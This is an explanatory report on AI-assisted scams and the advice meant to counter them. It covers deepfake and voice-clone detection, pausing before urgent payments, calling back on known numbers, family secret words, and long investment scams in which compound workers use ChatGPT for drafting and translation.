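The larger obstacle for phone calls is timing. According to Barrington and colleagues, forensic tools are better than people at distinguishing certain features of real and artificial voices, but they usually work on recordings rather than live calls. Monitoring every call would also raise privacy concerns. Developers could embed inaudible watermarks in generated speech, but scammers could switch to a generator that doesn't add them. Voice recognition at a bank compares a caller's voice with a stored record of the customer's. Tang and Groh warned that such a system would probably accept a clone as the customer, even when a listener would hear someone else.

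These error rates don't apply to consumer apps that check suspicious texts, links or recordings, and independent measurements of those apps are hard to find. In its infographic, the FBI recommends reverse image and video search, which looks for other copies of a picture or clip online. That can expose a scammer who has stolen a real person's photos, but a newly generated face may have no earlier copy to find.

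### Whether to keep looking for flaws

The experiments mostly support the remark by the FBI's Michael Machtinger that AI-made messages can look legitimate "to even the most trained individuals". In the scam-call experiment by Bhatti and colleagues, people who had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programs got an average of 9.6 of the 16 clips wrong, compared with 10 for all participants. *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (Gilbert, 2026) describes research in which generated faces fooled even people with exceptional face-recognition skills. These people made up 36 of the 125 participants, according to ANU's article of the same title (2026). But the remark is too pessimistic about still images, because a short lesson on the right generator raised ordinary people's accuracy to 94%.

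People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* were as confident about fake videos as about real ones, but less accurate on the fakes. In the scam-call experiment, half of the listeners were "very confident" in their judgments of two of the AI clips that most of them took for human. Gilbert reported that many people rely on outdated visual cues, and several of the FBI's signs are now among them.

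The evidence doesn't show that the FBI's lists make people overconfident. The general lesson given by Guo and colleagues produced no significant rise in confidence, and nobody appears to have tested people before and after they read the infographic. A person who notices a warped face or strange teeth has a reason to stop, and loses little by doing so. Lag and poor lip sync are weaker signs, because a bad connection also causes both. The danger is that someone will check all six signs, find nothing wrong and send the money, when a good fake would pass the same check. The infographic's heading, "How to detect a deepfake", could lead people to make that mistake, and the text under it includes no warning that a fake may have no visible flaws.

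The infographic would be safer if it started with its other list of warning signs: fear or urgency, unexpected requests for money or secrecy, and contact that is out of character for the supposed sender. Better software can't remove these signs as easily as it fixed unrealistic-looking teeth, because the scammer still has to ask for the money.

Looking for flaws, however well people do it, is also the wrong defense against much of the AI-related loss, because the signs concern faces and voices, and investment scammers can work mostly through written messages.

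## Pausing before an urgent payment

According to Malwarebytes, the FBI's June advice first tells people to doubt urgent demands for payment, especially in cryptocurrency or gift cards. This applies no matter how convincing the voice or video is.

The FBI's slogan for pausing before an urgent payment is "Take a Beat", which predates the bureau's AI figures. The FBI launched the campaign in August 2024, according to WTOP's *FBI wants you to ‘Take A Beat’* (2024). People had reported $1.6 billion in fraud losses between January and May of that year, $300 million more than in the same months of 2023. The bureau left the advice out of its announcement on AI in December 2024, four months after the campaign began.

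In a press release printed by the North Platte Post (2024), the FBI said that scammers often create "a false sense of urgency or isolation". Whether they use fear, sympathy, or promises of money, companionship or a job, they want the target to act immediately. The FBI's campaign tells people to resist the pressure, pause and assess the situation. By December 2025 the FBI had connected this advice with AI. In a holiday message reprinted by HCC, a local provider, FBI Director Kash Patel also told people to talk to their families.

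"Assess the situation" is vague advice for someone frightened. Zacharia Baldwin, an FBI supervisory special agent, was more specific in CBS News' *FBI launches "Take a Beat" campaign to stop holiday scams*. For a call claiming that your bank account has been hacked, he suggested checking whether you have an account at that bank and whether the purchases are accurate, then asking for a callback number. Calling back is safe only if you check the number independently, because a scammer can easily supply one.

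### How a pressure call works

The FBI described these calls in detail on 17 September 2026, in its announcement about scammers who impersonate police and other officials. A typical call goes like this:

1. The caller makes an accusation or announces an emergency. In most of the complaints, the caller links the target to a crime. Other callers mention missed jury duty or an expiring passport.
2. The caller threatens arrest, prosecution or a fine unless the target pays or helps to investigate the "real" criminals.
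3. The caller demands secrecy, refusing to speak to anyone else and urging the target not to tell family, friends, the bank or the police.
4. The caller keeps the target on the phone until the scam is over. This makes it harder to ask anyone for advice, even during a drive to the bank.
5. The caller asks for a payment that is hard to reverse, such as a wire, cryptocurrency, prepaid cards or cash for a courier.

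Some scammers pose as helpers instead. *Avoid Imposters*, a toolkit from the federal Administration for Community Living, describes someone who claims to be from a well-known business and reports suspicious activity on an account. They then transfer the call to a fake FBI or FTC official, who urges the target to move the money to "protect" it. In the scripted call in *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), an experiment on scam warnings, the caller similarly asks which banks the target uses, supposedly to freeze unauthorized accounts. A target who believes this story may not notice any demand for payment, because they think they are protecting their own money.

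According to the FBI, IC3 received nearly 61,000 complaints about law enforcement and government impersonation between January 2025 and July 2026, with losses of more than $1.6 billion. The 2025 Internet Crime Report counted about $798 million in such losses for 2025. If the FBI used the same definition both times, people lost about as much in the first seven months of 2026 as in all of 2025.

Average losses, calculated from the FBI's figures, were much higher for the more serious threats. They were about $700 when the caller claimed that a passport or license was expiring, $5,300 when the claim was about missed jury duty or a missed court date, and $77,000 when scammers posing as foreign police or diplomats threatened people with extradition or the loss of a passport. Scammers may also choose richer targets for the more elaborate stories, so the threat alone may not explain the difference.

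Some scammers now use AI to appear as officials on video calls, while others wear fake police uniforms and build mock offices. Only 260 of the 32,424 government impersonation complaints in 2025 mentioned AI. The advice to pause applies equally to both kinds of call, since it doesn't depend on how the scammer made the disguise.

### Payments that are hard to undo

The payment method matters because a victim who discovers the scam an hour later may still be able to recover a card payment but not a cryptocurrency transfer. The ratings below are approximate and assume that the victim approved the payment. US banks have stronger duties to refund electronic transfers that a thief made without the customer's permission.

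| Payment method | Chance of reversing it |
|---|---|
| Credit card | Good: the cardholder can dispute the charge |
| Personal check | Good until it clears, because the customer can stop payment |
| Debit card | Fair: the bank may dispute the charge, but the money has already left the account |
| Wire or other bank transfer | Poor once the scammer has moved the money out of the receiving account |
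| Payment app | Poor: the money usually arrives at once |
| Gift or prepaid card | Poor: the issuer can freeze only what the scammer hasn't spent |
| Cryptocurrency | Very poor: nobody can cancel a confirmed transfer, though an exchange may freeze coins that reach it |
| Cash or gold given to a courier | Very poor: the police have to find it |

Cryptocurrency kiosks combine two of the worst ways to pay, cash and cryptocurrency. A kiosk looks like a cash machine, but it takes in cash and sends cryptocurrency to an address the scammer supplies. The FBI received 13,460 complaints involving kiosks in 2025. The losses came to $389 million, 58% more than in 2024. People aged 60 or over lost $257 million of this, about two-thirds, at an average of about $41,600 each.

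Couriers take far more from each victim. The FBI counted about 725 complaints of gold courier scams in 2025, with losses of $311.8 million, or roughly $430,000 per complaint. The June wording singled out cryptocurrency and gift cards but not couriers, which is a serious omission.

The FBI's 2025 report also charts payment methods for six crime types. The methods are color-coded, and the percentages are easy to misread. *FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report*, from the law firm Adams and Reese, states that 86% of BEC payments involved cryptocurrency. That can't be right, because the FBI's tables link only 6% of BEC complaints to cryptocurrency. The 86% almost certainly refers to wires and other bank transfers, which fits Morris's view in *FBI Cybercrime Report Reveals $20.8 Billion Lost in 2025* that wires are central to BEC.

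For investment fraud, the largest figure in the chart is 72%, which ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams* (2026) correctly identifies as cryptocurrency. No single method exceeds 43% in the other four crime types. The shares below come from the report's cryptocurrency tables, which are clearer for those four types.

| Crime type | Share of complaints involving cryptocurrency | Share of losses involving cryptocurrency |
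|---|---|---|
| Investment | 84% | 84% |
| Tech or customer support | 36% | 57% |
| Extortion | 27% | 52% |
| Confidence and romance | 26% | 42% |
| Government impersonation | 18% | 35% |
| Business email compromise | 6% | 3% |

These shares may be somewhat too high, because IC3 applies the cryptocurrency label to any complaint that mentions virtual currency. Even so, suspicion of cryptocurrency would be most useful against investment fraud, where the scammer often doesn't need to rush the victim. It would do almost nothing against BEC, and about two-thirds of government impersonation losses didn't involve cryptocurrency.

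### Whether time pressure makes people easier to deceive

The best evidence for the advice, and for its limits, comes from an experiment in China. In *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility*, Lyu, Gao and Zhang (2025) asked participants to judge whether messages were legitimate, with or without time pressure. Half of the messages offered a gain and half threatened a loss, and the researchers adapted the fraudulent ones from real cases. Time pressure made participants more likely to fall for fraudulent threats of loss, but did not significantly change how likely they were to fall for fraudulent offers of gain.

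The researchers had predicted this difference. An offer that seems too good to be true is a strong clue that people can notice even in a hurry. A message about a compromised account has no such clue, so people need time to look for smaller inconsistencies. But participants only judged written scenarios. Nobody threatened them with arrest, and they had not spent weeks getting to know the sender.

Other research also suggests the effect is real but limited. In *Email fraud*, participants under time pressure made fewer correct decisions about emails, but the effect was relatively small. The review *Theoretical basis and occurrence of internet fraud victimisation* cites evidence that people focus on urgent cues in phishing emails and overlook the source, grammar and spelling. It also cites research in which the need for a quick decision made no difference to how people processed the emails.

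*Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) looked at actual payments and found that urgency was the clearest immediate signal associated with paying. The time and effort victims had already put in seemed to keep them engaged, but had less to do with the moment of payment. The data was self-reported, and victims may remember a scam as more urgent after they learn what it was.

None of these studies tested the FBI's advice. Removing a deadline in an experiment is easier than persuading a frightened person to ignore one while the caller is still talking. The job-scam researchers called for randomized experiments on cooling-off periods and other ways to slow payments.

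### Warnings at the moment of payment

A bank or payment app can interrupt a payment even if the customer has forgotten the advice. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Mental States*, interviewed 17 scam victims aged 18 to 25 and used the interviews to redesign the pop-up warnings on a payment platform. In a real-life test, more people heeded the new warnings. Two of the researchers worked for Ant Group, a payments company with an interest in the result, but the company also gave the team access to real transactions, which laboratory studies lack.

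The interviews help explain why people click past a warning. By the time it appears, the victim may have formed a relationship with the scammer and trust them more than a pop-up. Some victims said they had suspected a lie but felt they had to keep believing after losing a lot. Payment platforms also can't identify scams precisely, so they show many warnings on legitimate payments. Customers who see too many false alarms may stop reading the warnings.

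*The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* describes experiments in which people made safer choices when a mobile payment warning was red rather than blue, and when it gave an instruction rather than just information. The red warning was particularly effective when the risk was high.

A warning can also come during the call, before the victim reaches a payment screen. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024) tested spoken warnings with blind and sighted people on their own phones and found that people heeded them. But the test covered only the first step of the scam, when a recording asks the listener to press one. Hanging up on someone who has spent an hour threatening you with prison is much harder than ignoring a recording.

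### Rules about what officials never ask

The "Never Ever" campaign of June 2026 gives people a list of requests to refuse instead of asking them to assess a situation. Lois Greisman of the FTC said the campaign aims to provide simple, memorable rules for moments of fear, urgency or pressure, according to the Elder Justice Coordinating Council's *EJCC Meeting Summary* (2026).

The Social Security Administration's *World Elder Abuse Awareness Day* (2026) gives three of the rules. Nobody from the government will tell you to move your money to protect it, threaten to suspend your benefits unless you pay immediately, or demand payment by app, cryptocurrency, wire transfer or gift card. The longer list in GASA's *FTC’s Never EVER Campaign Helps Prevent Elder Financial Abuse* adds requests to keep a financial conversation secret or to hand cash, gold or gift cards to a courier.

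These rules are easier for a frightened person to follow than "Take a Beat." The person only has to check whether the request is on the list, not judge whether the official sounds genuine or the case number looks right. The rule about moving money is especially useful because it covers scammers who pose as helpers and never seem to demand a payment. Fake security alerts, many supposedly from a bank, lead to some of the largest impersonation losses, according to the FTC (2026), and the amount lost often depends only on how much money the victim has.

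Rules about what companies will never ask for can also stop scams in which the victim doesn't send a payment. The FBI counted about 4,700 complaints of account takeover in 2025, with $359.7 million in losses. In these scams, a scammer may pose as bank support to get the victim's login details, then move the money. The June advice about urgent payment demands doesn't clearly cover this, although "Take a Beat" also mentions personal information. At the council's June meeting, a banking representative said banks will never contact customers unexpectedly to ask for passwords, and a telecom representative said carriers will never ask for a security code in a high-pressure call.

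Some versions of the rule are too broad to be accurate, which makes them unsafe. The Administration for Community Living's *Join ACL in the Never EVER Campaign* (2026) says the government will never demand money or make threats. Tax authorities do both by mail, and someone who ignored a real tax bill could owe more. The FBI's September version is more precise, saying that officials will never demand payment by telephone or text message. It also rules out requests for prepaid cards, cryptocurrency or couriers by any means of contact.

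More importantly, the rules work only when the scammer impersonates an organization with predictable procedures. The FTC found that people reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, including nearly $1 billion to fake businesses and about $920 million to fake government officials. The remaining $1.6 billion or so went to other imposters, including people posing as relatives and romantic partners. No agency can publish a list of things a relative would never ask for, because a real relative might well need money urgently.

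### Where the advice fails

Doubting urgent demands helps most against government impersonation, tech support scams, extortion and distress scams, where victims usually pay out of fear. Assuming all the distress scam losses involved AI, these four types together account for about $34 million, or less than 4%, of the AI-related losses reported in 2025.

An urgent demand for payment can be genuine, however. Reports to the FTC of government imposters rose 40% in 2025, partly because of fake texts about unpaid tolls that threatened late fees or a suspended vehicle registration (FTC, 2026). Real toll operators charge late fees too, so a deadline doesn't show whether the debt is real, but it is a reason to check the bill through the operator's own website.

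Some scams don't rely on urgency. In business email compromise (BEC), a criminal may pose as an executive and demand a transfer within the hour, but can also send an ordinary-looking invoice with new bank details and wait for the normal payment date. An employee who questions only urgent requests would pay that invoice.

Slow investment scams are a much bigger gap in the advice to pause, because the victim may have weeks to think and still want to invest more. Pressure often comes only at the end, when the victim tries to withdraw the supposed profits and the scammers demand taxes and fees. Pausing then can prevent the last payment, but the victim has already lost the earlier ones.

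## Checking who is really calling or writing

A pause before paying gives people time to check who is asking for the money. The safest check is still the one the FBI described in December 2024, which is to hang up and call a number you have looked up yourself. The caller's name on the screen, the voice, and any link or phone number in a message all come from whoever made contact, so they can't confirm that person's identity.

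### What a scammer can copy

Caller ID is easy to fake. Starling Bank's *Safe Phrases* warns that scammers can "spoof" a call or text, making it appear to come from someone the target knows. Spoofing doesn't redirect outgoing calls, so anyone who dials a bank's real number reaches the bank, even if a scammer has displayed that number.

Other scammers use their own numbers. In its May 2025 announcement, the FBI described software that generates phone numbers not tied to a particular mobile phone, which lets a scammer pose as a friend or relative by text. Anyone who calls such a number back reaches the scammer again.

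A familiar voice is also weak evidence of who is calling, since most listeners in experiments by Barrington and colleagues mistook a clone for the real speaker. Arshad (2026) reports in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* that Kimberly Hyun, a marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion, found that people tend to be less guarded when a voice resembles one they know.

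Even genuine links are weak evidence that an email is real. In WMAR's *You're on a hit list*, Keith Custer, a supervisory special agent in the FBI's Baltimore office, described emails warning his father of fraudulent charges on his credit card. They gave the card's correct last four digits, and some of the links led to the card company's real website. Only the phone number was false. Custer investigates fraud for a living, and he still needed a minute to work this out. Someone who had learned to check links before clicking would probably have decided that the email was real and called the scammers. Calling the number printed on the back of the card would have avoided the problem.

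Scammers can also write to you from an account you already know. In March 2026 the FBI and CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, warned that Russian intelligence services had broken into thousands of accounts on messaging apps. The attackers could read the victims' messages and write to their contacts from those accounts. Ordinary criminals do the same with social media and email accounts, sending sob stories to everyone in the address book, according to Which?'s *5 ways to protect your family from scams*. Even a request in a years-old family chat therefore needs checking by phone.

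The table gives the procedure for three common cases. In each, the first step is to end the contact.

| Who seems to be asking | Whom to call, and where to find the number | If nobody answers | Before any money moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A relative in distress | The relative, on a number you already have | Call a friend, workplace or another relative, then the police | Speak to the relative or someone who is with them |
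| An executive or supplier | That person, on a number from the staff directory or original contract | Hold the payment | A second employee makes a separate check and approves it |
| An official or bank employee | The organization, on a number from a bank card, genuine letter or official website | Visit or write to the organization | Refuse any request to move money to "protect" it |

### A relative in distress

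Calling back is simple, but scammers try to prevent it. In May, a man phoned Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in California, and said a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter. According to Arshad, he played what sounded like the daughter crying for help, then cut it off and ordered Del Mastro not to speak. She followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico. When she couldn't find her daughter at the grocery store where she was supposed to be released, Del Mastro finally called her and learned that she had been at work the entire time.

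AARP reported that a similar call left a woman named Brightwell in tears on her kitchen floor. Her 16-year-old grandson checked a locator app on his phone and saw that his mother was at the hospital where she worked. He also contacted one of his mother's friends, who told Brightwell to stop talking to the scammers.

The grandson could check because he wasn't the one on the phone. A person too frightened to hang up on a supposed kidnapper can still write a note to someone nearby or text the relative during the call. A locator app also helps, but it shows only where the relative's phone is, and someone else may have it.

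Some fake kidnappers send pictures instead of playing a voice. The FBI announcement *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims* (5 December 2025) describes scammers who alter photos from social media to look like proof that they are holding someone. They usually make contact by text message and threaten violence unless the family pays at once. The altered picture may lack a tattoo or scar, or get the person's proportions wrong. Some scammers send it as a timed message that soon disappears, to keep the family from noticing these errors.

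The FBI recommended taking a screenshot or recording of the picture and always trying to contact the relative before considering paying a ransom. Contacting the relative is much stronger advice, because a good fake won't have errors such as a missing scar. The announcement doesn't mention AI, and ordinary photo editing could also produce such a fake.

Families can't check a demand by phoning a relative who really is missing, and the FBI warned that scammers may contact people who have posted missing-person information online. These families should involve the police before answering any demand, and ask whoever contacts them for something only the missing person would know.

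### An executive or supplier who wants a transfer

Business email compromise (BEC) calls for the same check, plus a second approver. In 2024, a finance worker in Hong Kong paid out about $25.6 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer of the engineering firm Arup. Arshad notes that the worker first suspected phishing but dropped the suspicion because the others on the call, who were also fake, looked and sounded like colleagues. If a scammer controls a video call, seeing several colleagues on it is no more reliable than seeing one.

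The second approver therefore needs to contact the executive separately. Someone who signs because a colleague says the boss called has not checked whether the call was real. The average loss in AI-related BEC complaints was about $224,000 in 2025, so even a slow check is worth the time.

Scammers try to prevent a call-back by saying that the boss can't be reached. In *Week 31* (2026), Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes this as a typical part of the scam. A company can counter it with a fixed rule that a payment waits until someone reaches the boss, however urgent the deal. Employees will follow that rule only if they trust that nobody will punish them for delaying a genuine payment.

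An employee of the password manager LastPass avoided a similar scam without having to judge whether the voice was real. An impostor using a deepfake of the chief executive, Karim Toubba, contacted the employee over WhatsApp with calls, texts and at least one voicemail. The employee ignored them because they came outside the company's normal channels and pressed for a quick response, then reported them to the security team, according to Biometric Update's *FBI warns of AI-generated voice scams impersonating government officials*.

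Many of these scams don't involve a boss. The House Financial Services Committee (2026) cited the Pine Bluff School District in Arkansas, which sent $3.2 million to scammers posing as a contractor. When a supplier seems to change its bank details, staff should call a known contact at the supplier. They should use the phone number in the original contract, because a scammer can print a new one on the invoice.

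### An official or a bank

When a caller claims to be from a bank, Lloyds (2026) recommends hanging up and using contact details from a bank card, an official website or genuine correspondence. It also tells customers to be honest with the bank about why they are moving money, because criminals often coach victims to lie. A customer who calls back and reaches the real bank but repeats a cover story may get no warning.

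Searching online for a bank's phone number is also risky, because scammers can buy search ads. The FBI recommends typing the web address of its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) directly and skipping sponsored search results, according to Help Net Security's *Fake FBI agents target people who already got scammed* (2026). The same precaution makes sense for a bank. IC3 never makes the first contact by phone, email or chat app, so anyone who does so in its name is an impostor.

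Some banks have made the check faster. Nationwide, a British lender, lets customers confirm in its app whether the call they are on is genuine, according to The Independent's *People receiving two scam calls each week on average, survey indicates* (2026). The article also reports a survey in which 28% of people were not confident of recognizing a genuine call from their bank. With the app, customers don't have to judge the call themselves, provided they open the app without following a link from the caller.

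Messages that claim to come from senior officials are harder to check, because few people have those officials' phone numbers. The FBI announced in May 2025 that people posing as senior US officials had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages since April. Many of the targets were current or former officials or their contacts. The impostors built rapport, and some then sent a malicious link, claiming it would move the conversation to another messaging platform. When they broke into an account, they got more names and numbers and could pose as someone the next target trusted.

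In one case, people pretending to be Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, contacted senators, governors and business leaders. Biometric Update reported that some of those contacted heard a voice like hers, and that the requests included money transfers and a list of people who might receive presidential pardons.

The FBI updated the warning on 19 December in *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), which traced the activity back to 2023. It described impostors who discussed trade policy, offered a meeting with the president or mentioned a possible seat on a company's board. Almost immediately, they asked to move the conversation to an encrypted app such as Signal or WhatsApp. Later they might ask for a passport copy, a wire transfer, an introduction to someone else, or a code that would let them copy the target's contact list.

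Someone who checks only when asked for money may already have given away the code or the passport. Other FBI advice covers this better than the June version does. It tells people to verify a sender's identity before responding. If someone they know seems to be using a new number or platform, it tells them to check this through a channel they have already confirmed. It also says to ask their security officials or the FBI if they still have doubts.

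Biometric Update also reported that the FBI urged institutions to install real-time deepfake detectors. Neither the May announcement nor the December update contains that advice.

### The family secret word

The June lists don't include a secret word, though the FBI has recommended one in at least four other places: its December 2024 announcement, both warnings about impersonated officials, and the warning about fake kidnappings. The infographic it made with the bankers' foundation also includes the advice.

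A secret word works like a password between two people. If only you and your daughter know it, a caller who can say it is probably your daughter. A scammer can collect samples of her voice from public videos, but the word won't be in them unless someone has said it there.

Starling Bank recommends a phrase that is simple but random, easy to remember and different from any password. The National Cybersecurity Alliance warns against birthdays and pet names, which scammers can often find online. The phrase can be weaker than a computer password because a caller gets only a guess or two before the other person hangs up. Two words picked at random from a list of 2,000 give 4 million combinations, which is enough. The title of *‘Coffee with mayo and onions’*, by the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, is a good model, but that phrase is no longer safe to use because it is public.

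Starling Bank advises against saving the phrase digitally and suggests paper if necessary, while the National Cybersecurity Alliance allows an encrypted password manager. Either is reasonable. The alliance also accepts sharing the phrase over an encrypted channel. This is riskier because someone who takes over a messaging account can read old messages despite the encryption, so it is safer to agree on the phrase in person.

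Families should ask for the code word whenever a relative unexpectedly requests money, passwords or secrecy, however genuine the voice sounds. The person making the request has to say the word. The other person should never say it first, hint at it or confirm a near miss. A grandmother who asks "Is it purple teapot?" has given the caller the word. A scammer could also phone the grandson first, pretending to be his grandmother, and ask him for it. Families should change the word after any such slip.

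In a fake kidnapping call, the caller poses as the kidnapper, and the family hears the supposed relative only briefly. Asking the relative for the family's secret word still helps, because a prepared recording can't answer. Software that generates speech during the call could answer, but the scammer would have to know the word to answer correctly.

Panic can make the person who gets the call forget to ask, or make a real relative who has just been in a crash forget the answer. A wrong answer is therefore a reason to hang up and call back, but not proof of fraud. Starling Bank similarly suggests ending the call, paying nothing and contacting the person on another platform. But in a 2024 survey done for the bank, 8% of more than 3,000 people in the UK said they would send the money even if the call seemed strange, according to The Independent's *AI voice cloning scam warning issued by bank*.

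The most common failure is probably that the family never agreed on a word. Surveys differ in whom they asked, but none found that many people have one:

| Survey | Who was asked | Share with a family word |
|---|---|---|
| Malwarebytes, 2026 | 1,500 adults in the US, UK and German-speaking countries | 18% |
| ABN AMRO | Dutch people who help someone with digital banking | About 17% |
| BNZ, 2025 | New Zealanders | 7% |

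The first figure comes from a report by Malwarebytes (2026), which sells security software, and the sample size comes from its press release. SecurityBrief UK reported 13% for the same survey, and it is unclear why the figures differ. The New Zealand figure comes from *AI scam fears drive shift in New Zealanders’ online behaviour* (2025), published by the bank BNZ.

No trial seems to have measured whether families with a secret word lose less money. The logic is sound, but people may forget to use the word when they are frightened. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), an interview study with blind and low-vision people, one participant's family agreed on code words after scammers used AI-generated voices to fake family emergencies among older people she knew. A spoken word is particularly useful to people who can't inspect a face or photo, but this one example doesn't show how often it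 works.

Families without a secret word can ask a personal question instead, as Wccftech suggested in June. This needs no preparation, but the answer can't be something found on social media or in old messages. Calling back is the better default for most people because it also needs no preparation and doesn't depend on anyone's memory. A secret word is most useful when calling back can't confirm who the caller is, for example when a relative has lost their phone and calls from a stranger's.

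### Limiting posted voice and video

Voice cloning needs little audio because the software has already learned from many other speakers. As *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) explains, one part of the system, the encoder, extracts a voice's distinctive features, such as tone, accent and rhythm, from a short sample. The decoder then applies those features to new speech. The operator can type the words, or speak them and have the software change the voice.

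Estimates of how much audio a voice clone needs range from a few seconds to about ten. Arshad cites tests by the security company McAfee in which three seconds produced an "85% match", while the NCSC says a convincing clone needs around ten seconds. Tang and Groh made the clones for their experiment from recordings that averaged about 12 seconds. The tools are also easy to get. Consumer Reports tested six cloning products in 2025 and found that four only required users to tick a box confirming they had the right to clone the voice.

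Scammers need so little audio that posting less often makes hardly any difference. Someone who cuts their public videos from 100 to 10 still leaves far more than ten seconds of speech. To protect their voice, they would have to remove or restrict nearly every recording of it, including clips posted by friends, schools and employers. The FBI's 2024 advice to make accounts private and limit followers is more useful than the June advice to limit what one shares publicly, because it covers old posts as well as new ones. Private accounts also protect the photographs that fake kidnappers alter.

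Scammers can also get recordings elsewhere. Starling Bank mentions voice notes in public group chats, and 19% of people in the Malwarebytes survey had turned off their voicemail recordings. Age UK's *AI scams* warns of friendly "survey" calls that record the person who answers. Ramsey's *Scammers use AI voice cloning to make fraudulent payments* reports that National Trading Standards identified callers in the UK who used a fake lifestyle survey to clone older people's voices and set up direct debits. This scam deceives a company rather than a relative, so a family's secret word can't help, and the victim may find out only by checking bank statements.

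Silent calls are less of a concern. The NCSC knows of no scam that used a voice cloned from a brief "hello", and thinks most silent calls are made to check whether a number is active. It has received reports of callers who keep someone talking to collect a voice sample, mainly in attacks on companies. That takes too much time for mass fraud, so the NCSC expects mass scammers to rely on public posts. This expectation is the best argument for the FBI's advice, since removing an easy source of audio might lead an opportunist to target someone else.

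It is unclear how many distress scams use a cloned voice. The Swiss NCSC regularly hears from people convinced they heard their own child on the phone, but it can't tell whether AI was involved. Under stress, people may mistake a stranger's sobbing for a voice they know. That could also have happened to Brightwell, who thinks scammers took her daughter's voice from a Facebook post. The NCSC describes reports of scams with cloned voices or interactive deepfakes as isolated cases, and Starling Bank says its customers haven't reported voice cloning. Switzerland and one British bank may not represent the United States, but scammers can clearly still fool people by acting, without AI.

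Many other scams need no recording of the victim's family. In the "Hi mum" scam, someone posing as a parent's child texts from a supposed new number and asks for money. A fake bank employee can use any voice, because the customer doesn't know what the real one sounds like. Fake investment endorsements typically use celebrities, who can't easily avoid appearing in public. Nor can many executives, whose cloned voices could be worth far more to a scammer than a teenager's. Distress scams and BEC, the scams most likely to clone the voice of a private person or an executive, account for only about 4% of AI-related losses, and much BEC relies on email alone.

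People nonetheless seem more willing to post less online than to agree on a secret word. In the BNZ survey, 55% of New Zealanders were limiting what they shared online to avoid scams, about eight times as many as had set up a secret word. Restricting an account takes a few minutes and also helps privacy, so there is little reason to discourage it. But a family with time for only one precaution should agree to hang up and call each other back, because that works even if the scammer already has a perfect recording.

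## Avoiding investment scams that build trust over weeks

Calling back protects people from a scammer who pretends to be someone they already know. In a long investment scam, the scammer poses as a new friend, partner or adviser, so a victim who calls the number they have reaches the scammer. The June 2026 advice offers little help with this, although investment complaints account for $632 million of the AI-related losses.

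Most of that money involved cryptocurrency. The FBI received 61,559 complaints about cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025, including those that didn't mention AI. Losses totaled $7.2 billion, or about $117,000 per complaint. People aged 60 or over lost an average of about $202,000.

### The stages of the scam

The FBI describes investment scams that can last for months. Scammers make contact through text messages, social media, advertisements or dating apps, and quickly move the conversation to a messaging app. They often introduce the victim to an investment group of supposed industry insiders. The victim sends cryptocurrency to a fake platform, sees false profits there and is offered loans to invest more. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the scammers demand taxes and fees, then disappear.

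| Stage | What AI can add | What the June advice can do |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | Invented profiles, varied opening messages, celebrity videos | Verification helps if the scammer uses a real person's or firm's name |
| Move to a messaging app | Translation and polished replies | Almost nothing |
| Weeks of conversation | Drafted replies, short video calls with a swapped face | Little, because the scammer isn't asking for money yet |
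| Investment group or personal tip | Videos of supposed experts | Verification helps if the victim checks the adviser with a regulator |
| First deposit on a fake platform | Little | Suspicion of cryptocurrency helps, but only if the victim applies it without an urgent demand |
| False profits, larger deposits and loans | More persuasive messages | Pausing helps if the scammer sets a deadline |
| "Taxes" on withdrawal | Little | Pausing can save the last payment |

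The advice to post less voice and video is missing from the table because it would offer almost no protection at any stage. Scammers don't need a recording of the victim, and they get most of the personal details they want by asking. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from these operations, mainly in Southeast Asia, and five victims. One trafficking victim described having to find out each target's age, job, city, family background, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations. The team then decided whether the target was worth pursuing.

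Scam workers drop people who have little money, seldom reply or keep expressing doubts, so someone who asks awkward questions in the first week may end the scam without proving that it is one.

Moving to a private app takes the conversation off the dating site or social network, which might have detected the scam. Over the next few weeks, the worker messages often, pretends to share the target's interests and presents a wealthy, self-made persona. One survivor posed as a successful woman in the beauty industry because most men wouldn't ask for details about it.

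If the target wants to see who is writing, the worker may make a short "verification" video call using face-swapping software. A target who tries to follow the advice on checking identity could easily end up trusting the scammer more. Even a genuine face would prove little, because the target has never met the person.

The fake trading platform is cheap; one trafficking victim had heard that a copy, with source code and a mobile version, cost a little over $200. The scammers choose the balance it displays. Some scammers allegedly boasted of their own returns and urged victims to borrow from friends, family and lenders, according to court records described in the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026). *Scams in the US are at a record high* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026) describes a widower named Simon who lost $800,000 to a fictitious woman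 called Emily and still had to repay $185,000 he had borrowed.

### How workers in scam compounds use AI

From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues also asked insiders about AI. All 34 people they interviewed in this period reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers routinely used it to improve the tone of rough drafts, translate messages into languages they didn't speak, and draft the next reply from a victim's chat history. A smaller share described trials of other uses, such as generating many versions of a "wrong number" text or helping one worker answer several victims at once.

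This is better evidence about AI in investment scams than the FBI's count of complaints, which links AI to only 7% of investment losses. The 34 interviewees are not a random sample, because the researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and personal contacts, but 34 out of 34 is still hard to reconcile with 7%. The FBI is probably right that many investment victims don't realize AI was involved, though its own comparison of loss figures couldn't show this.

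It is less clear how much difference the software makes, since a worker who uses ChatGPT to correct a sentence might have stolen the money anyway. No insider described a fully automated scam. The insiders said trafficked labor was still cheaper than paying for automated access to AI models, and that senior staff always handled the final stage, when the large payments come in.

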